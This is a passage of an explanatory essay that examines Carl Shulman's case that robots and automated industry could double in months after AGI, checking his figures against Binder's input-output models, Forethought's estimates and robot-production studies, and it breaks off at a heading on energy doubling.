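# Carl Shulman's case for rapid robot and industrial doubling after AGI

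## Shulman's claim and how the first robots would be built

Carl Shulman is an independent researcher who has spent about twenty years thinking about what would happen if cheap AI could do everything people can do. In June 2023 he gave a long interview to Dwarkesh Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast. In the first part, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, he argued that once AI can do human cognitive work, robots and the factories that build them could multiply with a doubling time of months. He extended and defended the argument in 2024, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*.

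A doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double. A stock of one million robots that doubles every six months reaches four million after a year and about a billion after five. If it doubled every twenty years, roughly the pace of the world economy today, it would reach only 1.2 million in five years.

The speed matters because a transition that takes two years instead of twenty leaves people far less time to understand AI systems, correct them and pass laws about them. It also affects the balance of power between states. In the second part of his 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman said that a major power left out of such an expansion would be helpless against one that had gone through it.

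Shulman's argument about robots assumed that an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid AI progress that feeds on itself because AI does the AI research, had already run most of its course. In 2023 he put the doubling time of AI software efficiency at about eight months. Automated research would shorten that to four months, then two, then one, until the gains available on existing hardware ran out. By then the computers used for a training run costing hundreds of billions of dollars could run tens or hundreds of millions of minds of roughly human scale. His argument required only that these minds match human abilities and add far more training, higher speed and a 168-hour working week, not that they think in some qualitatively better way. Such minds would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost.

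Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, explains in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) why AGI would change physical production so much. Today, a country that builds a second set of factories has nobody to staff them, so extra machines soon stop being useful. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the remaining fifth replaces worn-out equipment. If factories can also produce workers, in the form of robots and the chips that control them, the economy can reinvest its output in more capacity without running out of workers. Growth then compounds, and it needs only more copies of existing machines, not new inventions. This is usually called an industrial explosion.

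### Software, then machines, then hands

Shulman's steps are ordered by how much each depends on physical equipment that has to be built first. Better software comes first because every chip already in a data centre can run it immediately. A better chip takes months to reach production and doesn't improve the chips already installed.

Next, AI would use machines that computers can already steer. Shulman's example was the car. With the equivalent of hundreds of millions of researchers working on the problem, AI could quickly complete self-driving technology. By operating many cars and robots in parallel, it could also collect the data to train very good robot controllers. But there are few robots to control. By Shulman's figures, manufacturers were making hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year in 2023, and some of the nicer ones cost about $50,000 each.

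Shulman thought that once AI makes brainpower abundant, workers become more valuable for their physical work than for their thinking. An untrained worker could wear a headset connected to a phone, and an AI that sees and hears what the worker is doing could coach each movement. Billions of smartphones already exist, so this step needs little new hardware. He noted that even in an advanced factory, workers spend only a limited part of the day moving things, and much of the rest looking and deciding. If AI does the looking and deciding, the same workers can do more physical work, and office workers whose jobs AI has taken over can join them.

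Shulman estimated the gain from raising typical workers to rich-country productivity at five- to tenfold. He based this on incomes, which average on the order of $10,000 a year worldwide but exceed $100,000 for skilled workers in rich countries. He thought moving people out of offices could expand manual labour within a rich country by another factor of ten.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar total by a different route in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that they describe as rough. They multiplied three gains:

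- about 2× from more productive workers, since studies within single firms put the very best workers at 1.5 to 2 times the mean;
- about 3× from better-run organisations, which is the gap between top firms and the average;
- about 2× from people switching to manual work.

The product is 12, which they round to about 10.

The two estimates agree less than the headline numbers suggest. Shulman's range of five to ten excludes the switch from desk jobs to manual work. Without that switch, the Forethought figure is 6, near the bottom of his range. For the switch itself, Shulman allowed a factor of ten, while the Forethought note allows two. The estimates are also not fully independent, because an earlier report by Davidson on AI progress grew out of Shulman's work.

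The bigger doubt is whether workers would have the equipment to produce that much more. Workers in rich countries produce more partly because they have better machines, roads and power supplies, and top firms may well differ from average ones in the same way. A phone and a headset cannot replace a missing excavator. Shulman partly conceded this when he called his figure a naive view that ignores the delay in building new tools for the workers. The tenfold figure is best read as the gain once workers have those tools, with a smaller gain in the first months. Neither he nor Forethought estimates the size of that early gain.

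### Converting the car industry

Shulman expected much of this labour to go into making robots, and he looked to the car industry for the factories. The industry makes over 60 million cars a year and takes in over $2 trillion. He said that if it made the same mass of robots instead, it could produce a billion human-sized ones a year. An industry ten times larger, which he put at about a third of today's economy, could produce ten billion a year, more than one for every person alive.

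The arithmetic on mass holds up. A billion robots from 60 million cars is about 17 robots per car. At 70 kilograms each, 17 robots weigh just under 1.2 tonnes, less than most new cars.

But an estimate based on mass is generous. The car industry's $2 trillion in revenue would cover a billion robots only if each cost no more than $2,000. Binder expects a humanoid made at car-industry volumes to cost tens of thousands of dollars because, like a car, it contains metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors. At $20,000 each, a billion robots would cost ten times the car industry's revenue. Shulman granted that high-end robots are worth more per kilogram than cars, but replied that AI would remove most of the wage bill. He also expected mass production and better design to help, and suggested that a $50,000 robot might come down to $5,000. Even at that price, a billion robots a year would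 cost two and a half times the industry's present revenue.

Floor space gives a similar answer. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) took the target output of one humanoid plant, Agility's RoboFab, and cut it by 40% to allow for optimism. This gave about 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year, compared with about 0.1 vehicles for car factories. At that rate, the world's car plants would make about 55 million robots a year. The estimate relies on a single plant that currently makes only a few hundred robots a year, and AI-designed production lines might make far more in the same space. Still, price and floor space both suggest a ratio closer to one robot per car than to seventeen.

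Shulman expected robots to be doing more physical work than people in less than a year. But if the converted plants make 55 million robots in their first year and each works three shifts, those robots replace about 165 million people, out of a world workforce of a few billion. If production then doubled every year, the stock would pass 800 million in the fourth year, and robots would match people's physical work only around then. Binder's model of the transition also starts more slowly, with robot output reaching tens of millions within a few years. A slow start does not by itself refute Shulman's claim about doubling in months, which he derived separately by comparing what a robot costs with what its work is worth.

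For the conversion itself, Shulman's precedent was American industry in the Second World War, which switched from civilian goods to weapons over several years and did it without superhuman managers. Denain and Rivière have collected the growth rates:

| Product | Yearly growth before the shock | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes | 1.25× | 2.8× | about 8 months |
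| US tanks | 2.57× | 4.47× | about 6 months |
| US synthetic rubber | about 1× | 4.65× | about 5 months |

The last column follows from the one before it. Output of complicated hardware has doubled in months before, under human managers. But this growth was limited to a short list of products, and the economy pulled workers, steel and machine tools away from everything else to make them. A new robot industry could draw on the rest of the economy in the same way for a while, so the comparison supports a fast first wave. It provides little evidence about whether a whole industrial base can double in months, since the American economy of the 1940s did not grow that fast.

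Conversion also takes time. A full retooling of an American car assembly plant can take six to ten months, which would use up most of Shulman's first year unless AI direction shortened it greatly. Tesla is now attempting such a conversion. According to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026), the company was installing the first production lines for its Optimus humanoid in the building where it used to make the Model S and Model X. By its results call for the second quarter of 2026, it had not publicly disclosed any verified production robots from the new line. Elon Musk told analysts that everything on the robot is new and that "there is no existing supply chain" for it. If Musk is right, a car company already has a building, a workforce and considerable experience, but has to find many of the parts elsewhere.

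### Dexterity, and the robots of late 2026

In 2023, Patel objected that existing robots may lack the dexterity for much of the physical labour in this scenario. Shulman agreed that there are not many robots and that hands are probably the scarcest part of them, but he blamed the scarcity largely on software. Manufacturers make robot hands in very small runs partly because nobody has the software to control them, and the small runs keep the hands expensive. Good control software would make larger runs worthwhile. Legs worried him less, since wheels work pretty well.

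The history of remote control supports his view. Operators have handled radioactive material with mechanical manipulators since the late 1940s, Binder notes, and surgeons have operated through them. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook that has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. In all these cases a human brain makes up for crude hardware, so the question is whether AI can do the same.

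By late 2026 it could do so for some tasks. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable robot-control model that November, and *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes the factory trial that accompanied it. On working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. They succeeded 96% of the time. Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, how long the task took or the pace of the line, so the robots cannot be compared with human workers, and one failure in 25 is a lot on a car line. The laboratory results are more varied. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026) lists success rates that rose from 0 to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29 to 75% for taking down a hanging mug, and from 0 to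 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

General-purpose language models have also become surprisingly good at controlling robots, though nobody built them mainly for that. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested them on ten household and light industrial tasks using a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1. Each model had five practice runs per task, then ten scored runs in new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 61 successes in 100 scored runs. It succeeded in every scored run on the toy piano, on the abacus and at fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought in. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. Nearly all of them failed at loading the dishwasher, and in 90 attempts across the models, only five dishes ended up in the rack. No model got any laundry to stay in the washing machine.

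Results on physical machines are lower but climbing quickly. The robotics company XDOF ran the same model on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 41.2% of the time, against 19.6% for its predecessor two months earlier, and that it tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no AI had managed in that test before. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds the same jump across five benchmarks the company has followed since January 2025. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in three months. Language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system designed for robots. Playground adds that robots are still slow and most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

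This is fairly good evidence for Shulman's reply to Patel. Success on one benchmark doubled in two months because a new language model came out, so control was limiting the robots more than their hands were. Their difficulty with laundry and dishes shows that control is still a problem.

Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* puts world output of humanoids at just over 20,000 in 2025, up from fewer than 2,000 the year before, with only about a tenth of them in real-world use. The Epoch AI study gives a lower figure of about 16,000, compared with about 570,000 industrial arms, whose yearly output takes around eight years to double. The market researcher TrendForce expects Chinese humanoid output to rise by 94% in 2026, according to I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026*. Unitree, one of the two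 biggest makers, has committed to expanding its capacity to 75,000 a year. Prices are already low enough for the starting point Shulman described. Unitree sells the child-sized G1 for around $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming at $20,000 for a full-size Optimus.

Denain and Rivière estimate how many humanoid robots could be built if, at the end of 2027, such robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and money were no obstacle. They consider production of 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

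Factories are a manageable part of the problem. Making 10 million robots a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with some 40,000 people to build them and perhaps 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. The tightest constraint is the reducer, a precision gear between motor and joint that trades speed for torque. The humanoid in the parts list needs six planetary reducers. The world makes about 3 million of those a year, which caps production at 500,000 robots. A demand shock could plausibly raise reducer output 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million robots a year. Dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current design has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if much of the industry followed, demand for reducers per robot could triple or more. However, making reducers doesn't require clean rooms, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding aggressively.

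Even 15 million a year is less than a sixtieth of Shulman's billion. Some of that gap comes from the study's assumptions. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run everything, and they mostly set aside robots that help to build robots, while Shulman assumes that AI directs every step. The rest comes from the supply of parts. A car plant handles plenty of steel and aluminium, but a humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision reducers, so a billion humanoids would need at least 20 billion.

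## How quickly an automated industry could copy itself

Existing factories and workers would build the first robots. Shulman's claim about growth after that depends on how long a set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment takes to produce another set of the same size. He based his initial estimate on ordinary prices and wages, then corrected for what they leave out.

### Payback times

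The payback time of a machine is how long it must work to produce as much value as it cost. Computer chips have the shortest payback times. In the 2024 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman gave the example of Nvidia's H100, a chip that cost about $30,000 and whose raw computing power he considered close to that of a human brain. Skilled professionals in rich countries often earn $100 an hour, so a chip doing such work would earn back its price in 300 hours, or less than two weeks of continuous running.

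Shulman based his estimate for robots on factory wages, saying on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a factory worker can earn $50,000 a year. A robot that works all 168 hours of the week does the work of about four such people, worth some $200,000 a year, and more if it works as well as the best employees. At a few hundred thousand dollars a year, a $50,000 robot repays its cost in two or three months. The payback time is six weeks in Binder's estimate, for a $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock, and five months in Forethought's note, for a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year.

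The calculation uses real wages and prices, but it assumes that AGI exists and that one chip can do one professional's work. An H100 has much less memory than a brain, so a brain-sized model would need many chips. Shulman answered that 1,000 chips could together hold such a model and run it thousands of times as often as a brain runs. Even if he was wrong by a factor of ten, a chip would pay for itself in about four months.

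Shulman agreed with Patel that this was a financial return, and said the physical return would diverge from it. One reason is that the $200,000 is based on today's wages. Once robots are plentiful, wages for physical work should fall, and a robot will earn less for moving the same number of boxes. The economist Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) presents a simple growth model in which wages first rise with computer productivity and can later fall as machines take over most jobs. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), the economists Trammell and Korinek find that wages may rise or fall, but that machines able to replicate themselves would dramatically raise growth. A short payback time therefore shows how eagerly investors would buy the first robots, but not how quickly the number of robots could double.

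The other reason is that the price of a robot includes only a small slice of the factory that made it.

### Paying for a factory in one year

Suppose a factory costs $1 billion and makes 10,000 robots a year. If its owner spreads the cost over ten years, the factory adds $10,000 to the cost of each robot. But if the whole industry has to double in a year, this year's output has to cover the full $1 billion for a second factory. The factory cost per robot is then $100,000, ten times as much, which is the factor Shulman used.

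The factor is closer to seven than ten. An industry that doubles every year through continuous growth spends about 69% of the value of its plant on new plant each year, whereas firms using ordinary accounting write off 10%. The factor is lower still for equipment that firms already write off over five years.

Shulman expected savings from AI and mass production, which might cut the cost of a $50,000 robot to $5,000 by normal accounting. The tenfold factory penalty would then raise it back to about $50,000. He concluded that the robot population could double in less than a year, and later in months.

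The tenfold saving is the least supported number in the calculation. Shulman gave reasons to expect a large saving but did not derive its size. Forethought very roughly estimates that human labour makes up half the cost of producing physical capital. Removing all of it would halve the cost, and larger scale and better technology would have to cut the rest fivefold. Forethought's note also collects evidence that, across the economy, production has to double about three times for costs to halve. At that pace, a fivefold reduction takes seven doublings, or roughly 130 times today's output. Production of humanoid robots could grow that much because it is still so small, but production of steel and concrete is already too large to do so. The tenfold saving is therefore plausible for the robots but doubtful for the buildings and heavy machinery around them.

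Fortunately for Shulman, the result depends less on this number than it first appears. The factory penalty itself depends on the doubling time, because an industry that grows more slowly has longer to pay for its factories. Take a $50,000 robot that does $250,000 of work a year, so that it pays for itself in 0.2 years. Apply the penalty to its whole cost and, as Shulman did, treat the corrected payback time as the doubling time, T. Then:

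T = 0.2 × (10 / T), so T² = 2 and T ≈ 1.4 years.

With the tenfold saving, 0.2 becomes 0.02 and T falls to about 0.45 years, or five and a half months. Without it, the robots would still double in 17 months, so a tenfold fall in cost speeds up doubling only about threefold.

### Chip plants and solar panels

In 2024 Shulman applied the same correction to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. TSMC had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and about $100 billion of plant and equipment on its balance sheet. If customers had to pay for all of that plant in a single year, prices would have to be about two and a half times as high. Even if the full $30,000 price of an H100 rose in proportion, the chip would still pay for itself in about a month of $100-an-hour work. Buyers could therefore afford to finance new chip plants quickly, but this calculation doesn't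 account for how long the plants take to build.

Energy also has a payback time, which is how long a power source must run to produce the energy used to build it. In the fourth part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, so its payback time is ten days. This limits how fast any economy running on those panels can grow, however cheap everything else becomes.

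Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the leading solar cells already generate as much energy as was used to make them in under a year, and that some studies put the figure at about two-thirds of a year for thin-film cells in equatorial deserts. Panels that took eight months to do this could double in number in about five and a half months if all their energy went into making more panels. But these studies spread the energy used to build a panel factory over the five or ten years in which it makes panels. As with robots, much more of that energy would have to be counted in the first year if growth were fast.

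He expected better technology to more than make up for this. Solar panels cost about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s and about $1 per watt by 2024, and he thought another tenfold improvement or so was well within physical limits. He also suggested that manufacturers could build panels that take less energy to make and wear out sooner. Together, he thought, these changes could cut the doubling time for energy to about a month. That would require a payback time of around six weeks with the factories included, five or six times better than the best figure he cited, and nobody has yet built the technology to achieve it. The price history is weak evidence for such a gain, because a panel can become cheaper through lower wages or larger plants without taking less energy to make.

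### What existing factories can produce

Davidson and Hadshar tried to estimate the doubling time with today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run it. One of their two methods, in Forethought's note, needs neither a robot price nor a wage. If a factory with $1 billion of equipment produces $1 billion of new equipment a year, equipment can double in a year. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. (The note prints billions where it means trillions, and its summary table has the fractions for both methods upside down. The worked text uses them the right way round.)

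They then shorten the two years to one year or less, mostly because they expect superhuman management to raise productivity two- to fourfold, a judgement with little data behind it. They also leave out the cost of labour because they think running factories day and night would more than compensate for it.

Davidson and Hadshar's other method, to which they give less weight, starts from the five-month payback and corrects it much as Shulman did. Over two years, a robot does about five times as much work as it does in five months. Factory costs per robot also rise fivefold, since the industry has two years instead of ten to pay for a factory. The two effects balance, so the doubling time is about two years. Davidson and Hadshar add that factories now take one to two years to build, and that a five-month doubling would mean building them in weeks. They settle on a doubling time of one to two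 years, then halve it to allow for the human thinking that AI would replace.

Both calculations and the main text of the note give a doubling time of about a year, but the appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years" for the first doublings. The longer estimate comes just after the observation that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years, so it may reflect that history.

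But the $5.4 trillion manufacturing figure excludes the expensive equipment used by the industries that supply factories with ore, electricity and transport. A full estimate requires tracing every purchase back through the economy.

### Growth with present methods

Binder did this in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, using official American input-output tables, which record what each of 398 sectors buys from the others. He added data on how much equipment each sector holds, how quickly it wears out and how many hours a week it runs. He assumed that technology stays fixed, so every industry keeps its present methods but uses robots and computers in place of workers.

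From such data one can calculate the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. Imagine an economy with only two products, steel and machines:

- making one machine a year takes one existing machine and two tonnes of steel;
- making one tonne of steel a year takes half a machine.

With 100 machines, the best plan is to have 50 make machines and 50 make steel. The steelmakers produce 100 tonnes, exactly what the others need to build 50 new machines. The economy grows at 50% a year and, if it adds machines continuously, doubles in about 1.4 years. If 80 machines made steel and 20 made machines, steel would pile up and the economy would gain only 20 new machines. Fast growth therefore requires the right mix of industries as well as good machines.

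The example also shows why progress in one industry has limited effects. If steelmaking needed half as many machines, the growth rate would rise only from 50% to 67%, because making machines would still take as much equipment as before.

For 398 sectors, the same calculation becomes a matrix equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists what each sector produces. A gives the goods that production uses up, D the goods that replace worn-out equipment, and B the equipment each sector must hold. All output left after A and D goes into new equipment, and g is the resulting growth rate. Only one mix of industries can sustain the highest possible g.

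Binder added costs and delays one at a time. The table shows the results for two ways of running the economy. In emergency operation, plants work around the clock, as in wartime, but stop for maintenance and cooling. In continuous operation, nothing stops. He expects a robot economy to fall between these two cases.

| Included in the model | Emergency operation: growth per year (doubling time) | Continuous operation: growth per year (doubling time) |
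|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Twice the capital for mining and fuel | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| Consumption by people | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

If everything is reinvested, the economy doubles in 9 to 14 months. Binder's calculations for other rich countries give similar results. These rates apply once the economy has the right mix of industries, which would take several years to reach.

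Cheaper robots would speed up growth surprisingly little, because robots account for only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing economy. Data centres account for 0.5%, construction for nearly a fifth and machinery for another sixth. Even free robots and computers would raise growth only from 0.79 to 0.85 a year. A tenfold saving on robots alone would do little to shorten Shulman's doubling time. The saving would have to extend to buildings and machine tools, where it is least plausible. More expensive robots would have a larger effect. Binder later wrote that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth, but in his own tables growth falls from 0.79 to 0.46, and the doubling time rises from 11 months to 18.

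Construction delays matter because a half-built factory produces nothing while the rest of the economy keeps growing. In an economy that doubles every ten months, materials tied up in construction for two years sit idle through more than two doublings. But the average wait is about half the construction time, because builders add materials as they go. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews could finish most structures in three to six months. In his table, he assumes an average wait of six months for structures, which is longer than that pace implies, and one month for equipment. Even if structures waited two years on average and equipment six months, the economy would still double in about 18 months.

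The power supply could matter more. The 0.70 in the table is based on the assumption that replacing fossil fuels and digging poorer ores doubles the capital needed for mining and fuel. Binder also modelled an economy that runs entirely on electricity from solar panels with batteries, and it grew at 0.45 a year before construction delays, doubling in 18 months. The 14-month figure is therefore too fast for an economy powered by today's kind of solar equipment.

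The last row depends on how much people choose to consume. Binder uses a standard economic model in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later. In this model, consumption cuts growth by nearly half. He suspects competition would push reinvestment higher. If two equal countries could both grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvested everything and the other only half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years.

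### Growth with other known methods

Assuming that production methods stay fixed is cautious, because firms chose today's methods when labour was expensive and equipment had decades to pay for itself. In the third part of his series, Binder lets methods change, but only to techniques that exist now or existed in the past. His central estimate becomes a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

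The change he trusts most is to stop paying for things that only human workers need, such as offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs. With faster construction, this alone gives 0.88 a year, or a doubling in about nine and a half months. Three further changes bring the rate to about 1.3 or 1.4:

- AI management would bring average plants closer to the best ones. Plants near the top of an industry get about 50% more from the same inputs, and Binder treats about a third of the spread between plants as something AI could remove.
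- Builders would make equipment cheaper and less durable. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment if the economy doubles every year, since by the end it would be a billionth of the size of everything around it.
- Industries would use more labour and less machinery, because robots and computers would do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage.

Binder also let his model choose the best method for each of 97 comparable products from tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. American industry in 1947 used more workers and less equipment for each tonne of steel than it does now, which becomes an advantage once labour is nearly free. Using only the products he could compare in physical units, and removing what human workers need, he gets a growth rate of 1.12 a year, or a doubling in a little over seven months. Adding the less certain products, better management and less durable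 equipment raises the rate to between 1.7 and 1.8, or a doubling in under five months.

The faster end of this range is uncertain. The limits on how cheaply builders could make each kind of equipment are rough estimates by the AI model Claude, not measurements. Binder also did not recalculate the effects of poorer ores and scarcer fuel. All these rates assume that people consume nothing. If they consumed as much as in his earlier model, four to eight months would become roughly eight to fifteen.

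Delays also matter more as growth speeds up. In Binder's simplest model, an economy doubles in about seven months if its equipment can reproduce itself twice a year but there is a six-month wait before new equipment starts work. Making the equipment twice as productive shortens the doubling time only to about five months, because the wait stays the same. Better machines cannot bring it down to weeks unless construction and delivery also become much faster.

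These results agree quite well with Shulman's rougher estimates. His calculation gives a doubling time of about 17 months without his tenfold saving, compared with Binder's 9 to 14 months if production methods stay the same. Including the saving shortens Shulman's figure to five and a half months, which is within Binder's range for other known methods. The agreement is partly luck, since they apply their savings to different things. The people involved also know each other's work, as Binder helped suggest the first method in the Forethought note and Davidson commented on Binder's drafts. But Binder's main inputs are public statistics on what industries buy and own, and they support a doubling time of about a year without any new invention beyond AGI and capable robots.

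An automated industry could also double in months using known methods if people reinvest nearly everything and Binder's less certain estimates are right. Binder thinks known methods cannot go much faster. In 2024, Shulman spoke of even faster growth, with energy doubling in a month and robotic machinery that might double twelve times in a year. These speeds would need new technology for power, construction and machine-building at the same time.

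## What the growth of living things shows about the speed limit

Shulman thought new technology could reach such speeds because living things already do. Some bacteria can collect energy and materials and build copies of themselves in under an hour, so no law of physics stops a self-copying system from doubling that fast. This does not tell us whether anyone can build a factory that does the same, or how long the engineering would take. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman first derived a doubling time of months from ordinary robots, then used biology to argue that even faster doubling is possible, so his estimate of months does not depend on the comparison with biology.

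### How fast organisms multiply

Shulman's most extreme example was bacteria, some of which divide every 20 to 60 minutes when food is abundant. *Unraveling the impact of pH, sodium concentration, and medium osmolality* gives the record time, 9.8 minutes, for the marine bacterium *Vibrio natriegens*. This is about half the time *E. coli* needs, though *V. natriegens* grows this fast mainly for short periods in rich broth. Shulman discounted these speeds because the equipment that supplies the food may take much longer to copy than the bacteria.

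Cyanobacteria, microbes that live on sunlight, are a fairer comparison. Shulman put their fastest doubling time at a day in 2023 and at 12 hours in 2024, and both figures are cautious. *Synechococcus elongatus UTEX 2973, a fast growing cyanobacterial chassis for biosynthesis* describes a strain that doubled in 1.9 hours at 41°C, under constant artificial light and with 3% carbon dioxide, about 70 times the concentration in ordinary air. The most widely used laboratory cyanobacterium takes five to six hours with extra carbon dioxide, according to the review *Toward Sustainability*. But the human economy supplies the lamps, heaters and gas, and the doubling time leaves out the work of producing them, much as a robot's price leaves out most of the cost of building its factory.

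Shulman's next example was duckweed, a tiny floating plant that he said doubles in a couple of days. That figure is right for good conditions. *Structural and functional properties of bacterial communities associated with rootless duckweed* gives a doubling time of one to two days for the genus *Wolffia*, the shortest among higher plants, but the growth rates in the same paper imply a range of 1.2 to 4.5 days. *Duckweed (Wolffia globosa, Wolffia arrhiza, and Lemna minor) as novel therapeutic food* gives four to five days.

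Fruit flies are the most interesting case because they have legs, wings, eyes and a brain. Shulman said they can multiply a hundredfold within weeks. If that takes three weeks, they double about every three days. In Forethought's note, Davidson and Hadshar calculate a doubling time of about one day, since a fly can mature in a week at 29°C and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Their calculation assumes every egg survives.

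In nature, organisms rarely sustain these rates. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that most of the ocean is effectively a desert, despite its sunlight, because nutrients sink and plants cannot build a pump to bring them back up. He used this to explain why an organised industry could capture far more energy than the biosphere does. The example also shows that one missing input can stop the growth of something that would otherwise double every day.

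### Do complex things copy themselves more slowly?

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that bigger and more complicated organisms multiply more slowly. Cyanobacteria can double in less than a day, insects in perhaps a week and mice in perhaps a couple of months. Human populations grow by at most about 4% a year, doubling in about 18 years. An economy that makes computer chips needs a huge variety of materials, so Wiblin suspected it might take years to copy itself.

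Shulman agreed that the trend is real but thought much of it comes from the difficulty of finding food. A wild chicken spends most of the energy it gets from food on looking for more. Farm chickens with unlimited feed grow much larger than a wild adult in just six weeks. Humans also have to learn. Each child needs years of education and practice, whereas developers can train an AI once, on thousands of chips in parallel, and copy it to every new machine.

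The point about learning answers the human example well, because robots don't need a childhood. The chickens show that a complicated body can grow much faster than it does in the wild. But a chicken gaining weight doesn't double the flock, and a hen still takes around five months to start laying. Farmers also supply the feed, warmth and shelter, and an industry that copies itself has to build the equivalent of these too.

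Neither reply deals with supply chains. An animal makes nearly all its parts inside its own body from food, while a robot's parts come from mines, smelters, gear works and chip plants, each of which needs machines from other factories. Binder's input-output calculation is better evidence on this point because it includes these supply chains, and it still gives a doubling time of about a year. Complexity therefore doesn't rule out doubling in a year or somewhat less, but living things provide little evidence that a long industrial supply chain could double in weeks.

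### Brains, chips and molecular machines

Shulman saw a problem with the comparison with flies. If people could make computers as efficiently as bodies make brains, computing power could grow extremely fast. But brains grow by cell division and partly random wiring, so no two are alike, and data can't be copied into them as a file. A new brain therefore has to learn from scratch, whereas a new chip can run an existing AI as soon as someone copies the data onto it.

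This caveat weakens his answer to Wiblin. Copying skills saves years of learning only if the economy has chips to copy them to. No living thing grows chips, which come from some of the most complicated factories on Earth.

Machines that reproduced like cells but exchanged data like computers would avoid the problem. The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed machinery that would build things molecule by molecule, using strong chemical bonds. Shulman thought such machines could produce robots and computers at "ludicrous speeds" if they worked, and he expected technology to surpass biology in some important ways. But scientists dispute whether the chemistry is practical. Shulman left molecular machines out of the 2023 argument because he thought he could reach many of the same conclusions from more widely accepted premises.

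Davidson and Hadshar do include them, as the last stage of the industrial explosion in Forethought's note. To estimate the top speed, they look at animals with brains, setting bacteria aside because they may be too simple to build up to complex machines. Fruit flies double in days. Rats, their more conservative example, double in about six weeks in good conditions. They conclude that a doubling time of days or weeks is a reasonable upper bound on how fast robots could double.

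Animal growth rates are better treated as rough reference points than as an upper bound on how fast robots and industry could double. Engineers might beat evolution, as they have with aircraft and solar cells. Or the limit might be slower than the rate at which rats multiply, because industry, unlike rats, has to build machinery such as lathes to reproduce itself.

### Extrapolating from falling costs

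Davidson and Hadshar also ask whether robots could reach such speeds before the Earth runs out of energy for them. They use experience curves, which describe how a product's cost falls as the total amount ever produced grows. Their calculation has three steps:

1. With today's physical technology and plentiful AI, robots double in about a year.
2. Five per cent of incoming sunlight could power 10^14 robots at 100 watts each. Manufacturers had made fewer than 10^5 humanoids by 2025, so production could grow about a billionfold.
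3. Each time costs halve, the growth rate doubles.

The result depends on how many times production must double before costs halve. That number has ranged from 0.2 for computer chips to 10 for some chemicals, energy technologies and farm products. Davidson and Hadshar use 1, 3 and 5. The middle column below shows their results from a one-year start.

The billionfold increase in humanoid robots is so large mainly because they are still rare, while steel, concrete and machine tools are already common. World energy use could grow only about a thousandfold before reaching the same limit, so the last column applies the same curves to a thousandfold increase in industry as a whole.

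| Production doublings needed to halve costs | Final doubling time after a billionfold increase | Final doubling time after a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 days | 3 months |
| 3 | 9 hours | 5 weeks |
| 1 | 0.03 seconds | 9 hours |

A robot population that doubles 30 times a second is absurd, so the steepest curve must break down long before that point. Even the middle estimate changes from hours to weeks when the calculation starts from the size of existing industry. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that factories, machines or infrastructure with a less favourable curve could hold back the whole system. The curves are a good reason to expect growth to speed up, but we can hardly use them to determine whether the final doubling time would be hours or months.

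### How fast energy production could double

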